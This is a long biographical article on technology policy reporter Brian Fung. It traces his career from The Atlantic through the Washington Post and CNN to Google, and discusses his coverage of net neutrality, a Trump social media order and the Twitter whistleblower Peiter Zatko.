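# Brian Fung: technology policy reporter at the Washington Post and CNN

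## Career from The Atlantic to Google

Brian Fung is a former technology reporter who covered the US government's dealings with technology and telecommunications companies from 2013 to 2024, first for National Journal, then for the Washington Post and CNN. Since September 2025 he has worked in communications at Google. As a reporter, he covered most of the major US disputes over technology policy, including whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike, how far officials may pressure social media companies over users' posts, and, towards the end, what rules should apply to artificial intelligence.

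Fung was a technology policy reporter, assigned to cover how government makes and enforces rules for technology companies. For most of the years he held that beat, AI was a minor subject in Washington. When Congress and the agencies turned to AI in 2023, much of the coverage fell to reporters who were already on the beat and had learned it by covering phone companies and social networks. By then, Fung had been writing for a decade about the agencies, laws and long-running disputes that were already part of technology policy.

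### The agencies and laws on the beat

Two agencies matter most for following the stories. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcast and, at times, internet access companies. The president fills its five seats with the Senate's consent, and no more than three commissioners may belong to one party, so a change of president usually brings a change of majority. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. If a company promises to keep its customers' data private and then sells it, the FTC can bring a case for deception.

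Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers may not block, slow or charge extra to favour particular websites or services. For example, a cable company that sells both television and internet access has a reason to slow a rival's video stream, and net neutrality forbids it. The long legal dispute has been over where the FCC gets the power to impose such a rule. Supporters usually cite Title II, the part of US communications law that lets the FCC regulate a service as a common carrier, as it does telephone companies. A common carrier must serve everyone who asks, on reasonable terms. The FTC has no authority over common carrier services, so it loses authority over internet access when the FCC puts that service under Title II and regains it when the FCC reverses the decision.

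Section 230, the subject of a separate dispute, is the 1996 US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue whoever wrote it, but ordinarily not Facebook. The law also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, which helps explain why politicians who think platforms remove too much and those who think they remove too little have both wanted to rewrite it.

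### Middlebury to National Journal

Fung grew up in the Washington area and studied political science at Middlebury College in Vermont, where he edited the campus newspaper in his senior year, according to TeleRead, a site about electronic publishing. He graduated in 2010 and took a master's degree in international relations at the London School of Economics the following year. Middlebury's *Sign up to meet Brian Fung '10, reporter, The Washington Post* (2018) says he also speaks Mandarin and Cantonese.

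Fung's first jobs were at Atlantic Media, which then owned both The Atlantic and National Journal. The Org's *Brian Fung*, a profile in an online directory of company staff, gives the fullest set of dates. It lists him as joining Atlantic Media's Chairman's Innovation Lab in November 2011 and becoming an associate editor at The Atlantic in April 2012. A directory is weaker evidence than an employer's announcement, but where trade publications reported a later move at the time, their dates match the profile's.

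At The Atlantic, Fung oversaw the website's international and health sections and helped launch Quartz, the company's business publication, according to *Brian Fung*, a biography on the website of the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit concerned with children's safety on the internet. The job was mostly editing, and technology was a small part of it. Before the Washington Post hired him, Fung had contributed to its technology and innovations channel, according to a contributor's note in The American Prospect, and had written for Foreign Policy and Talking Points Memo, a political news site.

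Technology became Fung's main beat in February 2013, when he moved to National Journal. Adweek's *Brian Fung to National Journal* described this as a move to a sister site to cover technology. National Journal had a narrower readership of legislative staff, lobbyists, officials and others who worked in and around Congress. Fung's title was technology correspondent, and FOSI credited him with leading the publication's technology coverage. He stayed about five months.

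### The Washington Post, 2013 to 2019

Fung joined the Post in July 2013 and wrote for The Switch, a section of its website with the tagline "where technology and politics connect". His early Post biography, quoted by TeleRead, listed his subjects as electronic privacy, national security and digital politics. These were timely subjects, because Edward Snowden's disclosures about National Security Agency surveillance had begun to appear in June, some of them in the Post.

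One of Fung's stories from this period drew particular notice. In late December 2014 he interviewed, by email, a man who called himself Ryan Cleary and claimed to be an administrator of Lizard Squad, a hacker group that had taken credit for knocking the PlayStation and Xbox gaming networks offline at Christmas. The man said that Lizard Squad had given some Sony employees' logins to Guardians of Peace, the group that had claimed responsibility for the break-in at Sony Pictures a few weeks earlier. The man had approached Fung, so Fung asked him to prove who he was through Twitter. A message appeared, but somebody deleted it before Fung had saved a copy.

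Fung told readers about the lost message and warned them that his source was not the Ryan Cleary convicted over earlier hacks. He later added an update saying that the security researcher Brian Krebs had reported on who the man might be. The check was still weak, because a Twitter message shows at most that the source controlled the account, not that his claim about the Sony logins was true. The FBI had blamed North Korea for the Sony attack ten days before the interview, but its finding left open whether Lizard Squad had helped. The story is best read as a report of what a self-described member claimed, and TeleRead also presents the man that way.

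Over the next few years, Fung's beat shifted from hackers and surveillance to the companies that own communications networks. A later Wisconsin Public Radio biography, *Brian Fung*, listed his subjects as telecommunications, internet access and "the shifting media economy". By October 2018, Middlebury listed them as telecommunications, media, cryptocurrencies and competition. Neither description still included privacy or national security. The change fits the news, since net neutrality was by then the largest fight in American telecommunications policy and Fung was covering it closely.

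The Post's readers included the officials and lobbyists who had read Fung at National Journal, but most were ordinary consumers, and he wrote for both. When Comcast announced that it would sell mobile phone service, he reported that it would cost $45 to $65 a month per line for unlimited data, or $12 a gigabyte. He also explained that Comcast was entering the phone business because internet use was shifting to mobile devices and the company needed a way to compete outside the home. The story is summarized in *Brian Fung*, from the Benton Institute, a foundation that follows communications policy.

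He also covered AT&T's $85 billion bid for the media company Time Warner as the Justice Department prepared to sue to block it. According to the Benton Institute's summary of his report, one of the department's central worries was that AT&T might deny rival providers such as Comcast and Verizon access to Time Warner's programmes. The government lost in court, and in June 2018 AT&T completed the purchase, which included Time Warner's news network, CNN. When Fung joined CNN the following spring, it therefore belonged to a company he had covered. Six years later he moved to Google, which he had also covered.

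### CNN, 2019 to 2024

Fung announced his move to CNN on Twitter on April 25, 2019. A Washington native, he thanked his colleagues at the Post and called it "a privilege to write for this hometown paper". Talking Biz News (2019), a site that follows business journalism, reported that he would start in May, appear on television, and cover technology, business and policy for both CNN Business and CNN Politics. Writing for both suited his beat, since a story about a Senate hearing on Facebook, for example, is both business and political news.

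CNN's audience was far larger and less specialised than the Post's. Everything on CNN's website was free at the time, and CNN also supplied its stories to local outlets, which ran Fung's under his name. He could not assume that a local station's readers had heard of Title II or the European Commission. KTVZ's *TikTok funds lawsuit by Montana users challenging statewide ban*, a page from a television station in central Oregon, links to several of his stories. One explained how the Biden administration would divide billions of dollars in broadband funding among the states. Another followed a senior European Union official around Silicon Valley on a trip to remind Twitter and other platforms of their duties under European rules.

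At CNN, Fung's main focus shifted from telecommunications to the government's dealings with social media platforms and, from 2023, to the first attempts to regulate AI. He also continued to cover his older subjects. Style Magazine's *Brian Fung, CNN*, a collection of his syndicated work, includes a story about the FCC fining wireless carriers for sharing their customers' locations without consent. The FCC announced those fines in April 2024, when he was already spending a good part of his time on AI.

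### The layoff, Twitch and Google

CNN laid Fung off in July 2024. On July 10 its chief executive, Mark Thompson, told staff in a memo that the network would cut about 100 of its roughly 3,500 jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *CNN to cut 100 jobs as it prepares to launch digital subscription* (2024) attributed the cuts to a steady fall in pay television subscribers, who provided most of CNN's revenue, and to its website, which drew huge traffic but whose advertising paid much less than television's. Thompson planned to build digital products that people would pay for, with the first due by the end of the year.

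The Washington Times (2024) reported that the memo also announced a push into artificial intelligence. Neither newspaper connected the AI plans to the job cuts, and Thompson did not say which departments would lose people. He named consumer advice and health as possible areas for paid products. Technology policy was not among his examples, but that is weak evidence of why any one reporter was let go.

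Two days later, Roush (2024) published Fung's statement in *CNN tech reporter Fung among the layoffs*. "We broke news and helped people make sense of it," Fung wrote of his colleagues, and he said he would stay for a few months and then rest. He kept working, and his byline is on a CNN story about the slow recovery from the worldwide computer outage of July 19, 2024, nine days after the memo. He left at the end of the year, after a little over five and a half years at the network.

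In January 2025 he started an independent channel on Twitch, a livestreaming site used mostly for watching other people play video games. He played games there and, in between, talked about technology and the media. Some of his material came from his old beat. On the morning the next stage of the government's antitrust case over Google's search business opened in Washington, Fung went on air to discuss it and planned to bring on a Bloomberg reporter who was at the courthouse. Viewers could stay afterwards to watch him play Escape from Tarkov, a shooting game known for its difficulty.

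The channel was his main public work for about nine months. On September 10, 2025, *Tech reporter Fung joins Google* (Roush, 2025) reported that he had become an external communications manager at the company. The Org lists this as his current position and places it in Google's search business and what the company calls its news ecosystem, meaning its relations with publishers. People in such jobs answer reporters' questions and present the company's position to the press. For Fung, this would involve representing Google's search engine to news organisations like his former employers, many of which depend on it for readers.

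Google was among the companies Fung had covered. Style Magazine carries a CNN story under his name about a federal judge's ruling that Google had illegally built monopoly power in web advertising. The judge ruled in April 2025, more than three months after Fung had left CNN. News organisations often write the background to a court story well before the decision, which may explain his byline. The ruling was a serious defeat for Google, which hired him five months later. This timing alone is not evidence that the prospect of a job there affected his reporting.

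## Net neutrality and telecom at the Washington Post, 2013 to 2019

Fung had been at the Post for six months when a federal appeals court threw out most of the FCC's net neutrality rules, and he followed the dispute for the rest of his time there. The people involved fought over how the law should classify broadband (high-speed internet access), and few argued in public that providers should block websites. The Communications Act has two categories that might fit broadband. A "telecommunications service" falls under Title II, while an "information service" falls under Title I and is regulated much more lightly. Only the first makes a provider a common carrier. The FCC changed broadband's classification three times between 2015 and 2024, and in 2025 a court ruled that the agency could not choose the classification itself.

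### The January 2014 ruling

In 2010 the FCC had forbidden internet providers to block websites or discriminate unreasonably among them, but it had left broadband classified as an information service under Title I. Verizon sued, and on January 14, 2014 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck down both bans. The judges reasoned that the bans imposed a common carrier's duty to carry everyone's traffic without discrimination, which the law does not let the FCC impose on an information service. They kept a rule requiring providers to disclose how they manage traffic.

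The judges also found that the FCC had some authority over broadband, so Verizon did not get everything it wanted. Verizon's general counsel, Randal Milch, acknowledged this in a blog post quoted in eWEEK's *FCC, Net Neutrality Lose Out to Verizon in District Court Ruling*, but welcomed the end of "last century's common carriage requirements".

That day Fung interviewed Tim Wu, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "net neutrality", for the Post's blog The Switch. Fung (2014), in *'A FEMA-level fail'*, first asked what the ruling meant for consumers, and Wu replied that AT&T could now stop its customers from reaching T-Mobile's customer service site. Wu said the FCC had chosen a water pistol when it had a battleship's guns in Title II. The headline came from his comparison of the FCC's legal strategy to the work of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, which had become known for failure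 after its handling of Hurricane Katrina.

Fung explained the law in short bracketed notes between Wu's sentences. One distinguished Title I from Title II, and another explained Wu's reference to medieval English law, which required ferry operators, innkeepers and blacksmiths to serve every customer. The notes let a newcomer follow a fairly technical argument. But Wu was an advocate as well as an expert, and the format gave neither the FCC nor Verizon a chance to answer him. Fung raised one objection, that reclassifying broadband would be politically hard. Boing Boing (2014), a technology and culture blog that shared Wu's view, reprinted his sharpest lines.

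Wu expected the FCC's new chairman, Tom Wheeler, to appeal. Wheeler chose to write new rules instead, and by that summer the public had filed more than a million comments on them, a record for the agency. Fung reported the count and examined how companies were trying to influence the outcome. Comcast was advertising itself as the only provider legally bound by "full" net neutrality. In a piece that the Benton Institute labelled commentary, Fung accepted that the claim was true but pointed out that the ads didn't mention the obligation would expire in 2018. In another article, he described Google as lobbying more quietly than before, often through industry groups, while publicly shaming providers whose networks delivered video slowly.

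### Obama, Wheeler and "split the baby"

On November 10, 2014, President Obama called on the FCC to put both wired and mobile broadband under Title II. He could not order the change because the FCC is an independent agency. FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler had spent months on a hybrid plan. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *President Obama pushes for net neutrality. What does the FCC do now?*, the plan would have regulated dealings between internet providers and content companies such as Netflix, while leaving the consumer side of the service largely alone. Wheeler (2014), in *FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler’s Statement on President Barack Obama’s Statement*, publicly called the president's contribution "important and welcome".

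The following evening the Post reported what Wheeler had been saying in private. Fung wrote the article with Nancy Scola, according to *President Obama, FCC head Tom Wheeler at odds over net-neutrality rules* (2014), a blog digest of it. Hours after Obama's announcement, Wheeler had met officials from Google, Yahoo, Etsy and other web companies at the FCC and told them he preferred a more nuanced solution, saying, "What I've got to figure out is how to split the baby."

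A longer extract in Media Confidential's *Chairman Wheeler* (2014) shows that the two reporters attributed that remark to four people who had attended. Several officials told them that Wheeler had also repeatedly said, "I am an independent agency." The reporters relied on government and industry officials and an anonymous Democratic congressional aide for their account of the White House's thinking. The aide described Obama as eager for a fight with Congress or the carriers.

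Fung and Scola explained how Obama and Wheeler differed on charges for faster internet service. Obama wanted to stop providers from selling their fastest speeds to the highest bidder, which could favour rich web firms over start-ups. Wheeler's proposals would have limited such charges, but critics thought they left providers too much room to favour some services.

Other outlets picked up the story within a day. Ragan (2014) wrote in the TIME article *FCC chair signals he won’t follow Obama’s lead on Internet rules* that the story relied on unnamed sources. The FCC objected that the Post had taken Wheeler's comments out of context, according to an update to *FCC head Tom Wheeler may reject Obama's plan for net neutrality* (2014).

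Techdirt, which supported Title II, made a more specific complaint. *Tom Wheeler Still Wants To 'Split The Baby'* (2014) reported that several people at the same meeting thought the Post's account was not entirely accurate. They said Wheeler had talked mostly about postponing a decision that many expected in December. Techdirt did not dispute the quotation and agreed that he was still interested in a hybrid. The accounts differed on whether he had already chosen a course or was asking for time.

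Later events fit Techdirt's version somewhat better. The FCC did not vote in December, and Wheeler supported Title II when it voted in February. But he could have meant what the Post reported and then changed his mind under pressure. The article's exact wording is also unclear. Hot Air's *FCC chair distances himself from Obama on Net Neutrality* (2014) quotes it as saying that Wheeler "preferred" a more nuanced solution, while Media Confidential's extract has "has preferred", which commits him to less. The Post may have softened the sentence after publication, or one of the two sites may have altered it.

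Hot Air, a conservative blog, also complained that the article took too long to mention that Obama had appointed Wheeler. Steve Blum (2014), a telecom consultant, made a more serious criticism in *FCC commissioners surf a common carrier wave*. He thought the article described the split well but wrongly treated the president and the chairman as equals. Wheeler had one vote out of five, and the two Republicans seemed opposed to any new regulation, so he needed his fellow Democrats. Fung and Scola had suggested that he might bring the other commissioners along. Blum correctly called Title II the safe bet.

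### The February 2015 vote

The FCC adopted the rules on February 26, 2015, by three votes to two, with both Republicans opposed. Fung's *The FCC approves strong net neutrality rules* began by explaining that it would become illegal for companies such as Verizon and Cox to slow down videos or games, or to sell "fast lanes" to websites willing to pay. He introduced Title II only later, as a law written to regulate phone companies, and compared the new rules to the regulation of a public utility.

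He also explained that the FCC was not using all of its new power. It had waived the parts of Title II that would have let it set retail prices, which the providers had feared most. But it had kept the power to examine, case by case, deals that give content companies better access to a provider's customers. Netflix, which Fung noted accounted for about a third of North American web traffic at peak times, had signed such a deal with Comcast the year before.

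Most of the sources were on the record this time. Fung quoted Wheeler and another Democratic commissioner, Mignon Clyburn, in favour of the rules. The opponents he quoted were Ajit Pai, a Republican commissioner, and James Cicconi of AT&T, who objected in a blog post to governing modern networks with a framework built for the telephone monopoly of the 1930s. Fung also reported a warning from analysts and industry lobbyists that a Republican victory in 2016 could lead the FCC to reverse everything.

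The article contained one legal error. Fung's first version said the FCC's new powers included making internet providers help pay for service to rural Americans, educators and the poor. The Post deleted this and added a correction, which appears in the copy posted by Midtown Blogger (2015). The mistake was easy to make because Title II requires telephone companies to pay into such a fund, but the FCC had decided not to extend that requirement to broadband for the time being.

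### From the 2016 ruling to the repeal

The providers sued, and on June 14, 2016 the D.C. Circuit upheld the rules. Two of the judges accepted both the move to Title II and the FCC's authority over connections between networks, according to a law firm's summary, *Divided D.C. Circuit Panel Upholds FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (Savage, 2016). The same court had ruled against the FCC in 2014, but the two decisions are consistent because the FCC had since put broadband in the category that permits common carrier duties. Courts at the time generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which helped the FCC in 2016 but also left a later commission free to read the law the other way.

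President Trump made Pai the FCC chairman in January 2017. Pai maintained that he supported net neutrality and opposed only Title II, and Fung wrote an explainer on how Pai could hold both positions. Fung wrote that net neutrality is a broad idea about how the internet should work, and that the FCC's rules were one attempt to defend it. According to the Benton Institute's summary, he described three possible next steps: the FCC could stop enforcing the rules, it could undo the reclassification, or Congress could write its own law. He later reported that a law was unlikely because Republicans needed some Democratic votes in the Senate and Democrats would not give up Title II.

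The Title II classification had also allowed the FCC to write privacy rules for internet providers, but in April 2017 Trump signed a bill repealing them. Fung interviewed Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and raised the industry's argument that internet providers shouldn't be treated differently from Google and Facebook, which already collected people's data. Berners-Lee answered that carrying data is like supplying water, because everything else depends on it, whereas people can choose whether to join a social network.

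In May 2017 the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the 2016 case. That month Fung also wrote about a little-known lawsuit, *FTC v. AT&T*. A panel in another circuit had ruled that the FTC had no authority over a company that ran any common carrier business, even over its other services. If that ruling stood, taking broadband out of Title II could leave both the FCC and the FTC without authority over AT&T's internet service. According to the Benton Institute, Fung opened by admitting that the case was technical, then explained why it might decide the future of net neutrality. In February 2018 a larger panel reversed the ruling and restored the FTC's authority.

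By then, the FCC had already voted three to two, on December 14, 2017, to return broadband to Title I, according to the Benton Foundation's *FCC Repeals 2015 Net Neutrality Protections* (2017). According to PBS's *FCC repeals net neutrality rules designed to provide equal access to internet*, the change let providers block or slow services, or charge for faster delivery, as long as they disclosed it. The order also barred states from passing contrary laws. Fung had reported before the vote that Comcast and Verizon were asking for such a ban.

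Wheeler, by then out of office, saw the repeal as regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is meant to police. In *A goal realized*, he argued that the providers had wanted since 2013 to move oversight from the FCC to the FTC, which could punish unfair or deceptive conduct only after the fact and had no expertise in networks. He added that AT&T was telling Washington that the FTC had plenty of authority while arguing in court that it had none. His account is partisan, since the FCC had repealed his own rules, but AT&T did contradict itself. The repeal took effect in June 2018, and Fung wrote a guide for the Post to what it would change for ordinary users.

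### Restoration and defeat

In October 2019, after Fung had moved to CNN, the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal but struck down the blanket ban on state laws. Democrats regained a majority at the FCC in 2023, and on April 25, 2024, the commission voted three to two to restore Title II and the rules. Fung was covering the FCC for CNN that month, including its fines for wireless carriers, so he probably wrote about the vote too.

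The rules never took effect. An appeals court in Cincinnati suspended them in August 2024 and struck them down on January 2, 2025, just after Fung had left CNN. The Supreme Court had told judges in June 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so the Cincinnati judges decided for themselves that broadband is an information service. A future FCC cannot easily reverse that by a vote, as earlier commissions had done, and the dispute has moved largely to Congress and the states. Broadband Breakfast, a trade news site, quoted a Stanford professor who recommended California's law as a model because it matched the lost federal protections. Five other states had their own laws.

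### Phone bills, 911 calls and dark patterns

Fung's other telecom reporting at the Post often began with a service that people paid for or depended on. In 2014 he reported on data that the District of Columbia's government had given the FCC about mobile calls to 911. Over six months in 2013, only 39,805 of 385,341 calls, about one in ten, came with an accurate location. Dispatchers often knew only which cell tower had handled the call, so finding a caller who could not speak might mean searching several city blocks. The Post had obtained the figures itself, so they are stronger evidence than most of what Fung had on the net neutrality fight.

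In 2018 he reported that AT&T had quietly raised an "administrative fee" on its mobile customers. Walt Piecyk, an analyst at the research firm BTIG, first estimated that the increase would bring in $800 million a year, then raised the figure to $970 million after learning that it also covered tablets and smartwatches. When congressional Democrats warned that summer that the FCC was about to charge people $225 to file a complaint, Fung read the proposal and found that it might not. The Benton Institute also lists him as the author of an article based on AT&T's internal records, which showed that the company had hired Trump's lawyer, Michael Cohen, for $600,000 to advise on its purchase of Time Warner and other matters.

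By his last months at the Post, Fung was covering much more than internet providers. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reprinted many of the articles, and its *Brian Fung The Washington Post* includes pieces on app makers trying to avoid Apple's and Google's stores and on Netflix's view that the video game Fortnite was a bigger rival than HBO. In February 2019 he covered a report that gave the United States an early lead over China in 5G, the next generation of mobile networks. The report came from Cisco, which had an interest in the subject because it sells network equipment. In April he explained the upheaval in the market for 5G modems, the chips that connect a phone to the network. That week, Apple settled a long legal fight with the chipmaker Qualcomm, and Intel gave up on making 5G modems for phones.

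Earlier that month he had written about "dark patterns", website and app designs that trick people into giving up their rights or their data. A typical example is a large, bright "accept" button beside a hard-to-find option to refuse. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, had introduced a bill to ban such designs on the largest online platforms, but it did not pass.

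## Social media platforms and government at CNN, 2019 to 2022

About three months after joining CNN, Fung obtained a summary of an executive order on social media that the White House was drafting. President Trump and other conservatives accused the largest platforms of suppressing their views, which the companies denied. The draft would have given the FCC and the FTC a role in judging how platforms treated political speech. The FTC's powers came up again in August 2022, when Fung and two colleagues reported a former Twitter executive's claim that the company had misled regulators about its security.

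### The draft order of August 2019

CNN published the story on August 9, 2019. A Utah radio station's copy, CNN's *White House proposal would have FCC and FTC police alleged social media* (2019), has no byline. In responses to it, TechFreedom, a libertarian-leaning think tank, called it "Brian Fung's CNN story", and a Los Angeles Times columnist wrote in *Hands off the internet, President Trump* (2019) that Fung had obtained the summary. Donie O'Sullivan, a CNN colleague, contributed reporting. Reason's *Trump's Social Media Executive Order Would Let Unelected Bureaucrats Police Online Speech* noted that Politico had already revealed that an order was in the works. Fung added details of a more recent version.

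The plan targeted the part of Section 230 that protects platforms when they remove material "in good faith". The law does not define good faith, and CNN explained that companies had generally received the benefit of the doubt.

The draft would have asked the FCC to define the term more narrowly. A platform would have lost the good-faith protection if it took down a post without notifying its author, or if the removal proved to be evidence of anticompetitive, unfair or deceptive practices. If Facebook deleted a post without telling its author, and the author sued, Facebook could no longer have relied on the good-faith protection to end the case. The author would still have needed a legal claim, and Facebook could still have argued that the First Amendment protects its choice of what to publish.

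The FTC would have considered the FCC's new policy when it investigated or sued companies. It would also have invited complaints from the public and worked with the FCC on a report about whether platforms were politically neutral. The White House had already counted more than 15,000 complaints of censorship. Any company with monthly users equal to at least an eighth of the US population, or about 41 million people, could have come under scrutiny. The summary named Facebook, Google, Instagram, Twitter, Pinterest and Snapchat.

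Fung had only a summary of the draft, but he also cited several people familiar with the plan. He told readers that the plan was at an early stage and might change. The White House declined to comment on the draft but pointed CNN to Trump's promise to "explore all regulatory and legislative solutions". CNN later corrected the story's description of what content could make a company liable under Section 230.

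### Objections from critics and the agencies

Berin Szóka, TechFreedom's president, told Fung that the FCC made no sense as the regulator: "They have rule-making authority, but no jurisdiction." In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that the Constitution barred the government from punishing websites under a vague standard of unfair moderation. She predicted a quick court challenge. The columnist, who had covered Section 230's passage through Congress, held that lawmakers had wanted companies to feel free to remove offensive material and had not meant to protect only neutral platforms.

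People close to the industry complained to CNN that the administration was attacking platforms for removing too much content while also blaming them for removing too little. On the day the story appeared, the White House was due to meet technology companies about violent extremism online.

Later in August, CNN reported that FCC and FTC officials also had doubts about the White House plan. They had met privately in July with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that advises the White House on telecommunications. One person familiar with the meeting said a key issue was whether the plan was constitutional. SouthGATV, a local station, carried a copy of the CNN story, *Federal officials raise concerns about White House plan*. Its byline is unconfirmed, so this report credits CNN rather than Fung in particular.

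The meeting also concerned NTIA. The president could not order independent agencies to act, so the draft would have had NTIA ask the FCC and the FTC to do so, according to three people familiar with the draft.

The follow-up also connected the plan to net neutrality. FCC Chairman Ajit Pai had repealed the net neutrality rules in 2017 while praising "regulatory restraint" towards the internet. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that supported the rules, argued that regulating social media would contradict everything the FCC had said in the repeal. If the agency claimed broad power over the internet under Section 230, he wrote, a court might throw out the repeal as arbitrary. Feld had an interest in seeing the repeal fail, but the plan did contradict the FCC's earlier position.

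### The 2020 order and its revocation

Trump signed an order on May 28, 2020, after Twitter attached fact checks to two of his tweets. In the Associated Press report *Trump escalates war on Twitter, social media protections*, Miller (2020) judged the order "more about politics than substance".

*Preventing Online Censorship* (2020), the order published in the Federal Register, supports most of what Fung and CNN had reported nine months earlier. It directed the Commerce Department to petition the FCC through NTIA within 60 days to clarify whether a platform could be acting in good faith if its removals were deceptive, broke its own terms of service or came without adequate notice and explanation. The FTC only had to "consider" taking action and publishing a report. The White House now counted over 16,000 complaints.

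In one respect, the order went further than the plan Fung had described. It asked the FCC to clarify when a platform that removed posts outside the good-faith rule might also lose Section 230's protection from liability for users' posts. The order also told federal agencies to review their advertising on platforms and directed the attorney general to propose legislation.

The Center for Democracy & Technology sued, as Llansó had predicted. *An angry Trump signs executive order cracking down on social media companies* (2020), from Georgetown University's Free Speech Project, lists the case. NTIA filed its petition on July 27, and the FCC took comments until mid-September, according to *Executive Order "Clarifies" (Rewrites) Online Speech Protections* (2020), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The Los Angeles Times columnist had expected Pai to reject any such request if he was consistent.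 Instead, Pai announced in October that he would begin writing rules, but he left office in January 2021 without proposing any.

President Biden revoked the order on May 14, 2021. The White House's *Executive Order on the Revocation of Certain Presidential Actions and Technical Amendment* (2021) also directed agencies to consider rescinding anything they had done to carry out the 2020 order. Trump rescinded Biden's revocation when he returned to office in January 2025, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) lists it among that day's rescissions. This alone probably did not bring the 2020 order back into force, and the order's deadlines had long passed.

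The objection about independence is much weaker now than in 2019. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Trump had lawfully fired an FTC commissioner without cause, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). A president who wanted the FTC to examine platforms for political bias would no longer need to go through the Commerce Department. The ruling did not settle the First Amendment objection.

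### Peiter Zatko's disclosure

On August 23, 2022, CNN and the Washington Post both published stories based on a whistleblower's disclosure about Twitter that each had obtained. CNN credited the Post in its first sentence. CNN's main article, *Ex-Twitter exec blows the whistle, alleging reckless and negligent cybersecurity policies*, carried the names of O'Sullivan, Duffy and Fung but did not indicate who had done which part.

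The whistleblower was Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker called "Mudge" who had first testified to Congress about computer security in 1998. He had since held senior jobs at Google and the Defense Department. Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey hired him after hackers took over the accounts of Joe Biden, Barack Obama and other famous people in 2020. Twitter fired Zatko in January 2022, two months after Parag Agrawal replaced Dorsey as chief executive.

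Zatko's disclosure was about 200 pages long, including exhibits. In July he had sent it to congressional committees and agencies including the FTC, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. CNN said it got its copy from a senior Democratic aide in Congress. The reporters also interviewed Zatko and his lawyer, John Tye, and sent Twitter more than 50 specific questions.

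Zatko's main complaint was that too many people had access to Twitter's most sensitive systems. He said about half the workforce did, including all the engineers, and alleged that the company kept no record of who had entered the live system or what they had done there. He also claimed that about half of Twitter's 500,000 servers ran outdated software. Four in ten employee devices fell short of basic security standards, according to estimates in internal reports.

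Zatko also accused Agrawal and other executives of hiding these problems from the board. He said they told him to report his first findings orally rather than in writing, and to present selected data that gave a false impression of progress. He alleged that the US government had warned Twitter that at least one employee was working for a foreign intelligence service. He added that Agrawal had once suggested complying with Russian demands that could have led to censorship or surveillance. Twitter dropped the idea, and the disclosure gave no details.

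The most serious allegation for regulators concerned a 2011 FTC order. The agency had accused Twitter of mishandling private information and giving too many employees access to its central controls, and the company had agreed to maintain a comprehensive security programme. Zatko claimed that it had "never been in compliance". Jon Leibowitz, the FTC's chairman in 2011, told CNN that a violation could cost Twitter billions of dollars. He called whether there had been one "a big if", but thought the FTC should consider putting the responsible executives under order too.

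The article left out a newer FTC order against Twitter, issued in May 2022, two months before Zatko filed his disclosure. MediaPost's *Musk To FTC* (2026) explains that the order settled allegations that Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses for security and then used them to target advertising. Readers needed to know that the agency had acted against Twitter's privacy practices just before it heard from Zatko.

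### Twitter's reply and the dispute over bots

Twitter said it had fired Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance" and called his account a false narrative. In response to some of the technical claims, it said that engineers could enter the live system only with a specific business reason and that automated checks kept out laptops with outdated software. It also pointed to outside audits filed with the FTC and said Zatko had not taken part in them.

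The article included Twitter's answers alongside the allegations and noted which questions the company had not answered. Twitter said it began a deletion process when people closed their accounts, but would not say whether it usually completed that process. It did not respond to specific questions about foreign agents. This left some of Zatko's claims unrebutted, though it doesn't prove them.

An unnamed person familiar with Zatko's time at Twitter told CNN that the company had investigated several of his claims and found them unpersuasive. The person also thought Zatko misunderstood what the FTC required. O'Sullivan and colleagues also had documents, including internal security reports from Zatko's time at Twitter, which are fairly strong evidence. Zatko's February 2022 letter to the board is weaker evidence, because he wrote it after the company had fired him and it mostly repeats his own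 view.

Zatko made his claims while Elon Musk was trying to back out of buying Twitter for $44 billion. Musk accused the company of understating how many of its accounts were automated, or bots. Twitter reported that fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" were fake or spam. That group included only accounts that might see an advertisement and left out bots that Twitter already knew about. Zatko argued that the figure therefore obscured how many bots were on the whole platform. Even if he was right, the 5% figure could still be accurate, and Musk needed it to be false.

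Tye told CNN that Zatko had not been in contact with Musk and had begun the whistleblower process before Musk became involved with Twitter. CNN also reported that Zatko might receive up to 30% of any large SEC fine resulting from his information, but Tye said a reward had played no part in Zatko's decision. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the dispute came to trial.

### The Senate hearing and the FTC

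Zatko testified under subpoena to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 13, 2022 (Hendrix, 2022, *Transcript*). He said under oath that Twitter's leaders were misleading the public, lawmakers, regulators and their own board (PBS). In his prepared remarks, he described "10 years of overdue critical security issues" (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2022). He also told the senators that a Twitter employee could take over all of their accounts (The Hill, *Four takeaways from the Twitter whistleblower hearing*).

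Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked the whistleblower whether he had personally heard Twitter misrepresent anything to the FTC in a call or meeting. Carpenter (2022), in *Why Twitter executives shouldn’t sweat a whistleblower’s Senate testimony too much*, singled out her question as unusually pointed for a congressional hearing. It mattered because a witness who heard a false statement is stronger than one who inferred it from documents. Twitter responded that the hearing "only confirms" that the allegations were full of inconsistencies, according to SFist (2022), a San Francisco news site. The Senate Judiciary Committee posted the disclosure and its exhibits on its hearing page, *Data Security at Risk* (2022), so readers could check the news reports against them.

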